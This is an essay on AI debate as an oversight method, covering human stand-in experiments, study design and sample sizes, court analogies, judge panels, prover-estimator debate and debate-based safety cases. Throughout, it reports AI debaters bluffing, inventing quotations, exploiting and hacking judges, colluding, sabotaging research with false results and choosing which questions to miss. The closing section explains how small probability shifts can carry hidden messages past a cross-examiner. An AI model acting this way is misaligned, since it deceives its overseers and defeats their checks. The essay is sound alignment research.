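Rebuttals may help more in training than Elasky's results suggest. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations from the solution and accusing the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy nearly to its level with the stronger judge, although the replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, also found that extra rounds of debate made judges harder to exploit. Instead of training the debaters, they generated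 many answers and kept those that did best with the judge, which similarly rewards tricks that happen to work. Elasky's debaters hadn't been selected or trained to fool their judges, so there was less for a rebuttal to correct.

Kenton and colleagues also tried basing the critic's reward on the truth, which was possible only because they had the correct answers. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

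## How should trained advocates be used in experiments that stand in for AI?

AI systems now argue about as well as good human debaters, or better, so a lack of arguing ability is no longer a reason to have people stand in for them. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates and won 51% of the time. Raters scored it higher than the people for clarity and confidence, and about the same for evidence and originality. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a larger AI advantage in nearly 19,000 conversations, in which the human persuaders included world championship debaters.

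A researcher who just needs a persuasive debater should therefore use an AI system. But people still have some advantages.

### What people can still add

One advantage of using people is that researchers can brief them on new rules in an hour and then ask them what was confusing. If an AI model plays badly, it is harder to tell whether the problem is the rules or the model. This has already happened with prover-estimator debate, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed as an answer to obfuscated arguments. In this format, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true.

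Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small AI models to play the two roles, and the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the game instead of arguing truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and say that the models' size isn't the whole explanation. They may be right, but they started with a model of only a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability.

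People are also willing to lie when an experiment requires it. Developers train most AI models to be honest, which can spoil a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to stick to one general view of the subject, to keep the two models from drifting towards the same position and merely wording it differently. A developer could train a model to lie more freely, but the results would then depend on how well that training had worked.

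Finally, people can explain their strategies afterwards. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues learned that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence against his answer can say that the story contains none, but may do better by appearing to cooperate if the judge is getting suspicious. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which tricks their debate training prevented. But people's explanations aren't always reliable, as the American judges' written reasons in the war crimes experiment showed.

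### The case against using people

Human debates are slow and expensive. Michael's team took almost a year, from first pilots to final results, to collect and analyse 413 sessions, and AI models did the arguing in 163 of those. People may also give themselves away when they lie, in ways an AI system wouldn't.

The most serious objection is that people don't get enough practice. In the sessions that Michael's team analysed, the 19 participants each argued for a false answer about 11 times on average. An AI system in training might do so thousands of times and find a more convincing lie.

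In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell worried mainly that an experiment would make a method look safe when it wasn't. They thought a result showing that a method fails would be easier to believe, since supervising AI should get harder as the systems improve. They also expected a comparison between two formats to be more reliable than an estimate of either one's accuracy.

Experiments with people are therefore more useful for finding flaws in a method, or choosing between two versions of it, than for certifying that it works. Even a failure needs checking, because the honest side may have overlooked important evidence, as often happened when the judges in Michael's study were wrong.

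### What the AI Security Institute has asked for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside research through its Alignment Project. *Cognitive Science*, part of the project's research agenda, calls for human trials of oversight methods that AI models can't yet carry out. As models improve, fewer methods will need human stand-ins for this reason, but people's other advantages may last longer.

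OpenAI's researchers proposed cross-examining a saved copy of a debater in 2020, and AISI wants to know whether this also helps in debates between people. The best substitute for the copy is probably a teammate who hasn't seen the later part of the debate, as OpenAI's researchers suggested. Similarly, courts often keep witnesses out of the room so that they can't adjust their stories to fit earlier testimony. Policy debaters already work in pairs, so each has a teammate who could take the place of the copy.

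AISI also asks for a trial of prover-estimator debate with human participants. Guan and Hou have since tested the method on AI models, but their results don't show how people would play it. The person estimating probabilities would need practice first, because people tend to be overconfident, as Michael's judges were when they felt nearly certain.

The agenda includes two smaller requests, one for trial runs to improve the design of these studies and one for tests of whether small changes to a debate produce very different verdicts. For example, a researcher could reword one sentence in a finished debate and show the two versions to different judges.

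Funding is available for this work. AISI lists 2025 grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also proposes a workshop to get more cognitive scientists working on how weaker judges can supervise stronger systems.

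### Choosing the task

A good first study would repeat the comparison between debate and consultancy. The 2023 result is encouraging but only just significant, and researchers need a reliable baseline before they can tell whether cross-examination improves on it.

Researchers could adapt a suitable task from moot courts, whose organisers give every team the same fixed record of a case. The researchers could commission about 50 fictional case files, each containing witness statements, emails and test reports about an event such as a factory fire. Only the advocates would read the file, and the judge would have to choose between two explanations of the event. The table shows how this task measures up against Irving and Askell's nine criteria for a good task.

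| Criterion | Would the case files meet it? |
|---|---|
| The true answer is known | Yes, because the writer decides what happened |
| The false answer is plausible | Yes, if people who haven't read the file are split about evenly |
| The debaters know more than the judge | Yes, because only they have the file |
| A full proof is too long for the debate | Yes, if no single quotation settles the question |
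| The judge can check some facts | Yes, if the website marks genuine quotations |
| Nothing in the liar's manner gives the lie away | Only if the format hides response times and other clues |
| There are enough questions and people | Yes, but 50 files would take a lot of writing |
| The task tests a known bias (optional) | It could, for example by making the culprit likeable |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | More than science fiction is, but less than a real investigation |

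The criteria partly conflict, because a question has to be hard enough for a lie to be believable but easy enough for everyone who reads the file to agree on the answer. Before the study, the researchers should have several people read each file without a time limit, and drop any question those readers disagree on. The judge also needs something to check. As Irving and Askell point out, debaters can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only they saw.

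A judge today could ask a chatbot what happens in the stories that Michael's team used, because they came from a public archive. New case files avoid that problem. But like those stories, they won't test obfuscated arguments well. For that, researchers would need questions like OpenAI's physics puzzles.

### Preparing the advocates

Most experts have little practice at making up a consistent false story, but Irving and Askell suggested that lawyers might be an exception. Lawyers are used to large files and hostile questions, but their professional rules forbid them to lie to a court. Debaters are used to arguing for a side they were assigned minutes earlier, though they can lose a round for misquoting a source. Both groups are better trained in selecting and framing facts than in inventing them. A sensible experiment would recruit some of each and compare how often each group deceives a judge.

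Each advocate should defend the true answer and the false one equally often, as in switch-side debate. This lets researchers separate the effect of skill from the effect of the side. Suppose judges are right in 85% of debates when Ann defends the truth against Ben, and in 65% when Ben defends it against Ann. The average, 75%, shows how well the format works for this pair. Ann's greater skill raises accuracy 10 points above that average when she defends the truth and lowers it 10 points below when she defends the false answer.

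Moot teams rehearse in front of people who interrupt them constantly. Advocates assigned to lie in this study would need similar rehearsals, in which practice judges interrupt and look for flaws in each false story before a real judge hears it. Advocates should also share the lies that worked, as policy debate squads share their files, so that each benefits from everyone's practice. The practice judges should not also serve as real judges, because they would have learned the advocates' tricks.

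Michael's team paid debaters by the hour and ranked them on leaderboards. A cash prize for winning would probably make them try harder. When most of the evidence was against them, Lind's law students tried harder because they could earn more. The prize should be the same for both sides, or advocates may save their effort for the side that pays more.

### Preparing the judges

Although courts generally like jurors to see a witness's face, this study should use only text, because an AI liar wouldn't blush or hesitate. Michael's team revealed the two speeches in a debate at the same time, but a consultant has no opponent to wait for, so the website should release every speech after the same delay. To check for remaining clues, the researchers could blank out the facts in some speeches and see whether outsiders can guess who is lying more often than chance, which would mean the advocates' style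 reveals it.

The World Universities Debating Championship trains its judges, and some tournaments test theirs. Experiments could copy the simple procedure Liu and colleagues used. Their judges had to pass a comprehension check, complete a practice round with immediate feedback, and spend a minimum time on each speech before moving on. The team later excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading too fast. A longer study could also teach judges to estimate probabilities. Irving and Askell mention evidence that brief training of this kind still helped forecasters a year or two later.

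If researchers want to use only the best judges, they should choose them by their accuracy on one set of debates and measure their accuracy again on another. A judge who is right 84% of the time has about a one in four chance of getting eight debates in a row right, so some perfect records are due to luck.

### Recording beliefs and explaining losses

The advocates should read the file and privately estimate how likely each answer is to be true before they learn which side they will argue. They should give new estimates after the debate. The judge shouldn't see any of these estimates, just as lawyers normally keep their personal opinion of a case from the court.

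These records would show when an advocate sincerely believes the false answer, in which case the debate doesn't test whether the judge can spot a lie. They would also help researchers check whether belief affects how well people argue, as Carro and colleagues found it does for AI debaters. The records would help identify bad questions too. Michael's debaters thought the official answer was wrong or debatable about 13% of the time. They would also show whether advocates still persuade themselves of their side when the file contains the answer.

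After a tournament round, judges explain their decision and coaches go over what went wrong. Michael's feedback form had similar questions for debaters about why they had won or lost and how well each side had used its evidence. A dishonest advocate who loses should also say which other lies she considered.

A second advocate could then take over a small sample of the lost debates, starting just before the mistake that lost each one. If he wins with the same false answer, the first advocate lost because he lacked skill, not because the position was too weak. The sample should be small because replaying debates takes a long time. One of OpenAI's early debates took many hours because the debaters could take back their moves.

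### How many debates does the study need?

Suppose judges are right with probability p₁ in debates and p₂ in consultancies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgements in each format. For the 84% and 74% that Michael's team found, n is about 260. The team had 154 debates and 96 consultancies, which gave it slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true gap of ten points. When a small study does find a significant gap, luck has often made the gap look bigger than it is. If the true figures are 81% and 74%, the new study would need about 555 judgements per format.

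These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. If each judge gives m verdicts in one format, and the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The variation in skill among Michael's judges implies a ρ of about 0.06. With eight verdicts per judge, this raises the number of judgements needed per format by a factor of 1.42, from 260 to about 370. With 20 verdicts per judge, the study needs about 555. By the same calculation, the 448 debates (an average of 8.8 per judge) and 448 consultancies (6.6 per judge) that Rahman and colleagues collected are equivalent to only about 305 and 335 independent judgements.

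Sharing case files has a similar effect, because some files are easier than others. If each file appears in eight debates and the correlation between verdicts on the same file is 0.05, this adds another 0.35 to the factor and brings the total to about 460. Michael's data show no clear sign of such a correlation, but with fewer than three debates per story, one could easily have gone undetected.

Much of this increase disappears if every judge hears as many debates as consultancies and every file appears equally often in both. A sharp judge or an easy file then raises both averages, so the difference between them hardly changes. But a judge whom a consultant has just fooled may be more suspicious in her next debate.

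Researchers can also get independent judgements by giving each judge a single question, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, but this leaves no time to train the judges properly. A compromise is to give each person a few questions. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people using an AI model to answer questions, each participant answered four from a pool of 192, one on each of four topics. Showing one finished debate to several judges requires no extra debates, but it adds less information than the number of judges suggests. If the correlation between their verdicts is 0.3, five judges provide only about as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The judges also can't ask questions.

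A balanced study with 400 debates and 400 consultancies would leave some margin. Each of 100 judges would hear four debates and four consultancies, and each of 30 advocates would argue 40 times, 20 of those for the false answer. At £25 an hour and two hours per person per session, wages would come to about £100,000. The case files, the website and the researchers' time would cost extra, but the total could still fit within a large AISI grant.

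Testing cross-examination would be harder. If it raised accuracy in debates from 84% to 89%, the researchers would need about 730 judgements each with and without it to detect the difference. They could use fewer if they chose questions where liars had already won by shifting the meaning of a word, since cross-examination should help most there.

### Evidence and analogy

Some of these recommendations have better support than others. Three follow fairly directly from what researchers have observed: hiding response times, because liars take longer to write; paying for wins, because paid partisans search harder when the facts are against them; and requiring an extra round, because judges sometimes stop too early. Drawing sides after the advocates have read the file also has some support, because negotiators in the motorcycle experiments settled more often when they learned their roles late.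 The case for training judges in probability comes from forecasting, a related but different skill.

The case for the practice bench and for debriefing losers rests mainly on analogy. Moot teams and debaters are convinced that both help, but their experience doesn't show that rehearsal makes people better liars. No one has shown that debaters or lawyers deceive judges better than, say, good poker players would. The study could test the practice bench by giving it to a random half of the advocates.

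### How the study could mislead

Even a careful study would differ from real debates between strong AI systems. The table shows which way each difference would probably push the results.

| Problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Advocates are reluctant to lie or haven't practised enough | Debate looks too accurate |
| The liar's style gives her away | Debate looks too accurate |
| Judges get help from a chatbot | Debate probably looks too accurate |
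| The advocates' only advantage is having read the file | Debate looks too accurate |
| Judges know that one side is always lying | Debate looks too accurate |
| Honest advocates overlook evidence | Debate looks less accurate than it could be |
| Some official answers are wrong | Debate looks less accurate than it is |
| The consultant is wrong half the time | Debate's lead over consultancy looks too large |
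| The analysis treats repeated verdicts as independent | The result looks more certain than it is |

Judges in these experiments stay alert because they know there is a lie to find. In real oversight, most of what a person checks may be fine, and AISI warns that this makes it hard to keep paying attention.

The researchers can't assume that the errors in opposite directions cancel out, but they can measure some of them. The most useful check is probably how accuracy changes as the advocates gain experience. Suppose judges are right in 88% of debates in the first quarter of the study and 80% in the last. The average might still be 84%, as in 2023, but the liars would be improving faster than the honest advocates and the judges, and nobody would know how far accuracy would eventually fall.

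## Which practices carry over to the oversight of AI systems?

Courts have centuries of experience with skilled advocates who may be wrong, and Michael and colleagues (2023) compare AI debate with litigation. They list familiar complaints about adversarial trials. The side with the better lawyer may win. American prosecutors have more money than the defence and get help from the police and forensic laboratories. Each side can surprise the other with evidence it has kept secret, and lawyers' handling of witnesses can distort the facts. Trials are also so slow and costly that many defendants accept plea bargains, sometimes against their interests.

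Developers can remove some of these faults. If the same model argues both sides, neither side has a more skilled advocate, and a long debate between AI systems costs far less than one between people. But developers can't simply switch to an inquisitorial procedure, because they would need an AI investigator that reliably seeks the truth, and getting AI systems to do that is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

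### How AI debate differs from a trial

A lawyer who lies to a court can lose her licence, and even if judges only learn to distrust her, her next case will be harder. But an AI debater has no career to protect, and while developers can lower its reward when a judge catches a falsehood, a falsehood the judge misses gets the same reward as an honest argument. Courts can also order outsiders to testify or hand over documents, whereas the judge in an AI debate often sees only what the debaters present.

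The biggest difference between human advocates and AI debaters is probably how much they can practice before the same judge. A former Supreme Court clerk has an edge with the justice she worked for, but an AI debater in training may argue before one judge many thousands of times and be adjusted in response to the verdicts, which no human advocate has done.

Developers can copy an AI debater, return it to an earlier state, and run the same debate again with the speaking order reversed. They can also match the debaters exactly. Even then, one side may be easier to argue, as it was for the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained.

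### Sides, order and length

Assigning sides works well in experiments that test a judge. For supervising real work, it makes more sense to let the AI system choose its answer. Developers want to know what it would say if it weren't assigned a side, and rewarding it for winning with a wrong answer could teach it to deceive. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters in training should produce their own answers and defend them.

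When debaters choose their own sides, two copies of a model may pick the same wrong answer, leaving nobody to argue against it. Michael and colleagues also warn against training only with models that developers have already made helpful and honest. Some dishonest strategies might then appear only in much more capable systems, before honest debaters have learned to counter them. Occasional debates with assigned sides would help reveal these strategies earlier.

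When speeches alternate, the second speaker can answer the first's latest point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous speeches in every round because an earlier experiment found that judges favoured the second speaker. But simultaneous speeches leave each new argument unanswered until the next round. Simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns, as in Michael's debates, seem a sensible compromise.

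Reversing the order of the two sides is a useful check on the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had AI judges choose between two answers, then choose again with the answers' positions swapped. A small Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 15%. A developer could run every debate in both orders and treat a changed verdict as undecided, which would take about twice the compute.

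Word limits restrained Kenton's critic but made its writing somewhat less clear. Weak judges probably need these limits most. On Yang's measure of bias towards answers padded with empty text, the small Qwen3 model scored 0.55 and the MiniMax models about 0.13.

The case for fixing the number of rounds is weaker. Michael and colleagues think debaters make more reliable claims when another round might always follow, since an opponent could still expose a false claim. The ban on new arguments in a final debate speech also keeps debaters from making claims that an opponent can't answer.

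### Quotation, disclosure and cross-examination

Debate leagues need opponents to catch false quotations, but software can check an AI debater's quotations instantly, which makes the check practical wherever debaters rely on a text. Michael and colleagues suggest extending such checks to other evidence, for example by letting judges run the code in a debate about a computer program.

Genuine quotations can still mislead. In Michael's experiment, the human consultants quoted about 402 characters per round, more than the two debaters' combined 362, yet judges did worse with consultants. Some knowledge also can't be quoted. An expert who has seen thousands of cases may recognise a pattern without being able to point to a passage that proves it.

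A duty to disclose unfavourable evidence is harder to copy because it depends partly on the advocate's honesty. Kenton's team asked their critic to be candid, but training made it less so. Developers can more easily copy the rule that each side in a lawsuit must hand over its documents. If they give both debaters the same files, neither can surprise the other with hidden evidence, but the judge still won't learn about evidence that both leave out.

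Cross-examining a saved copy of an AI debater should work better than cross-examining a person, but OpenAI's researchers published no accuracy figures for it. Training might also teach every copy of a model to tell the same false story. The questioner would then find a contradiction only if the story conflicted with something the judge could check.

Judges can ask questions too. In some of Michael's consultancies, judges used careful questioning to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. Getting such evidence will probably become harder as experts become more capable and the body of evidence grows.

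### Panels of judges

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Five such judges are right 84% of the time. But judges often make the same mistakes. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues let a judge's chance of being right vary from question to question, so that the whole panel tends to do well on easy questions and badly on deceptive ones. They use a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judges' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s = 1/ρ − 1. With p = 0.7, the model gives these results:

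| Correlation between errors | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.3 | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| 0.7 | 70.4% | 70.6% |

At a correlation of 0.7, four extra judges add less than one percentage point. When Yang and colleagues formed panels by asking one model several times, the correlation was about 0.7 for the MiniMax models and at least 0.94 for Qwen3. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

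*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear advantage for mixed juries over the best single judge. A jury of three language models gave the same wrong answer on 82 of 83 questions that a specialised judging model had confidently got wrong. Some of the official answers may have been wrong, but a larger jury is unlikely to correct mistakes this widely shared.

The voting rule also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) analysed 27 cases in which a panel of three AI judges chose one side even though the evidence conflicted. All three judges made this mistake in 14 cases. In the other 13, one judge flagged the conflict but was outvoted, so requiring unanimity would have prevented those mistakes.

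Requiring judges to be unanimous makes it harder for any answer to pass, including a correct one. Three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would all accept a wrong answer only 2.7% of the time, but a right one only 34% of the time. More accurate judges would reject fewer right answers. In *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), small unanimous panels of strong models let through fewer faulty database queries while still approving most of the good ones they would otherwise have passed.

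Panels of judges could help more against a debater who can steer the debate. When a judge rules only on one small disputed claim, a liar can look for a claim she is likely to get wrong. Suppose she is wrong about 1% of small claims and the liar can choose among 200. There is an 87% chance that she is wrong about at least one of them. If three judges made independent errors, their majority would be wrong about only 0.03% of claims, and the liar's chance of finding one would fall to about 6%. If they shared all their errors, it would stay at 87%.

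Voudouris, Witte and Akata discuss this danger in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites their theoretical argument that a diverse jury could reduce judge hacking, but that adding jurors with the same biases wouldn't help. Its own experiments mostly fit that view. Enlarging AI panels from three members to seven made no significant difference, and discussion improved only the diverse panels.

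But the debaters in those experiments defended fixed statements and weren't trained against the jury, so they couldn't search for its weaknesses. Developers who can use more judges should look for ones that make different mistakes, and should measure how often the judges are wrong on the same cases.

### The burden of proof

An AI debate needs a burden of proof as much as a trial does, because a judge may not know whether an unanswered claim is true or just hard to refute. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has positively proved its answer. This rule is safer but makes debate much less powerful, because the judge can no longer treat a failure to refute a claim as evidence for it.

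Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put the whole burden of proof on the AI system that makes the claim. A person checks small parts of its argument one at a time. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of time.

Adding checks keeps out more false claims, but also more true ones. If a false claim passes each check at most 75% of the time, its chance of passing 11 checks is at most about 4% (0.75¹¹). True claims can also fail, because people make mistakes when checking and an AI system may give a poor answer to a fair question. A true claim that passes each check 98% of the time will pass all 11 only about 80% of the time.

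The 75% figure is hard to establish. Someone checking a conference schedule for clashes can pick entries at random and calculate her chance of missing one. But for a claim like "this research plan is sound", nobody knows how often a false version would pass. Zhang and colleagues take such figures as given, and their simulations used AI models instead of people.

### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

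In prover-estimator debate, the honest debater doesn't have to find the error in an obfuscated argument. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to work out where his estimates are wrong. If she doesn't know where the error in her own argument is, she can't show that his doubts are misplaced.

This works only if small errors in Bob's estimates don't change the overall answer, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls the stability assumption. A long chain of reasoning can easily violate it. The conclusion of a 1,000-step argument is 37% likely if each step is 99.9% likely given the steps before it, but 90% likely if each step is 99.99% likely, and nobody can estimate probabilities finely enough to tell these two cases apart.

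The protocol gives no answer to an unstable question, which is better than a wrong answer but not very useful. UK AISI, where Buhl and her colleagues work, expects most real tasks to include at least one unstable step. For example, a debater may begin by interpreting the question, and the rest of the argument fails if that interpretation is wrong.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob can then either choose one to debate further or object that her case is too sensitive to small errors. If his objection is right, she loses.

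Suppose the two sides, Alice and Bob, agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has at least about a 26% chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she had said that 50 papers supported the claim, a single mistake could overturn her case, and a random check might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob could then object that her case is too sensitive to a single mistake.

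Each small claim can be split again until the pieces are simple enough for a person to judge. If Bob has a one in four chance of choosing a false claim at each of three levels, he reaches a false one at the bottom once in 64 attempts on average. About 190 attempts would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. If each claim were split into 99 smaller ones at every level, checking all the claims at the bottom would take 970,299 judgments.

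Li and colleagues prove that an honest debater does best by following their protocol on every question, whatever the opponent does. They also prove that no protocol can be fundamentally more efficient without assumptions about how people reach their judgments. Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average, and one debater's best strategy depends on the other's, which makes training harder.

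The new protocol has the same weakness as the old one when every step of an argument matters. Even a sound mathematical proof depends on every line being correct, so Bob could object to it as too sensitive. The theory also treats the human judge's final decision as correct by definition, so it offers no protection against a debater who steers the debate to a question the judge will get wrong.

### Appeals and penalties

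The AI counterpart of an appeal is to have a person or a stronger judge review an AI judge's verdict. Higher courts mostly see cases that the losing side appeals, but a developer can pick verdicts at random. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 of them, the judge's error rate is probably below 1%. But random checks can miss rare mistakes that a debater has learned to cause, and reviewers with the same weaknesses as the judge will uphold its errors. Michael and colleagues recommend checking AI judges against new human verdicts throughout training, as the debaters improve.

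A review also needs a full record. Yang and colleagues had pairs of AI judges discuss their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge worked with a strong one. But the software had counted every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. It didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion.

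In the original proposal for AI debate, judges would automatically vote against any debater they caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters also make mistakes. Their judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie, and they sometimes punished the honest debater by mistake. In one case the honest debater had misread the story, and in another the dishonest debater convinced the judge that the honest one was lying. At least once, a debater assigned the honest side lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

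A harsh penalty also makes false accusations more rewarding. American debate leagues reduce this problem by punishing accusers who fail to prove their claims. In AI debate, automatic penalties seem safest for falsehoods that software can confirm, such as invented quotations. Judges can weigh other suspected lies along with the rest of the evidence. Michael and colleagues expect stricter penalties to become more useful as debaters improve, because honest debaters will make fewer innocent mistakes.

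### What a safety case needs from judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the system through debate, then argue that the system has learned to debate well, that debating well makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining mistakes.

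Under this plan, the judges, who are people or AI models imitating them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them, but they don't have to understand the research as a whole. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments and covers only subjects on which its authors expect people to be less biased. In an online comment, marie db, one of the authors, says that smaller problems are probably easier for people to judge.

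Even a low error rate may not be enough. A system that randomly gets one question in 1,000 wrong will make about ten mistakes in 10,000 answers. Those mistakes may do little harm if, as in the sketch, the system works in a sealed datacentre that the company regularly resets. But UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced system might choose which questions to get wrong.

One of the institute's ideas is to assume that judges are wrong about some unknown fraction of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors in the worst possible places could change the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. The institute still lists how best to organise the human judging as an open problem.

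The two debaters might also cooperate to deceive the judge. As marie db points out, a debater that deliberately ignores a flaw gives up the reward for exposing it. The company would therefore need evidence that its debaters couldn't have earned much more by trying other strategies. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to get this evidence but have no reliable method yet, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong safety case of this kind.

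### When honest debaters reveal too much

Even if both debaters are honest and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debate may have influenced her in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can often choose among several true arguments that would win. Suppose a debater has to show that a drug is safe and has 20 sound studies to choose from. It could pick the ones that also make a particular manufacturer look good.

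Holland and colleagues measure this effect in a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination. The debater reports a probability in each round, and its opponent can challenge the figure only if it is clearly wrong. The opponent can't challenge a small shift up or down, so the debater can use one to reveal a hidden fact unrelated to the question.

For example, it might report 52% instead of 50% if the hidden fact is true, and 48% if it is false. After 10,000 rounds, about 5,200 outcomes would be "yes" in the first case and 4,800 in the second. Chance would typically move either total by only about 50, so anyone who knew what to look for could read the message. Halving the shift cuts the information revealed in each round to about a quarter, but more rounds can make up for the loss.

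Holland and colleagues propose having the cross-examiner look for small deviations that persist over many rounds. This leaves less room for hidden messages but makes more work for the judge, and it doesn't guarantee that a debate reveals nothing else. Courts face a simpler version of the problem when a lawyer slips a damaging but irrelevant fact into a proper answer. A trial judge can recognise and exclude that fact, whereas each figure in Holland's example looks harmless on its own.
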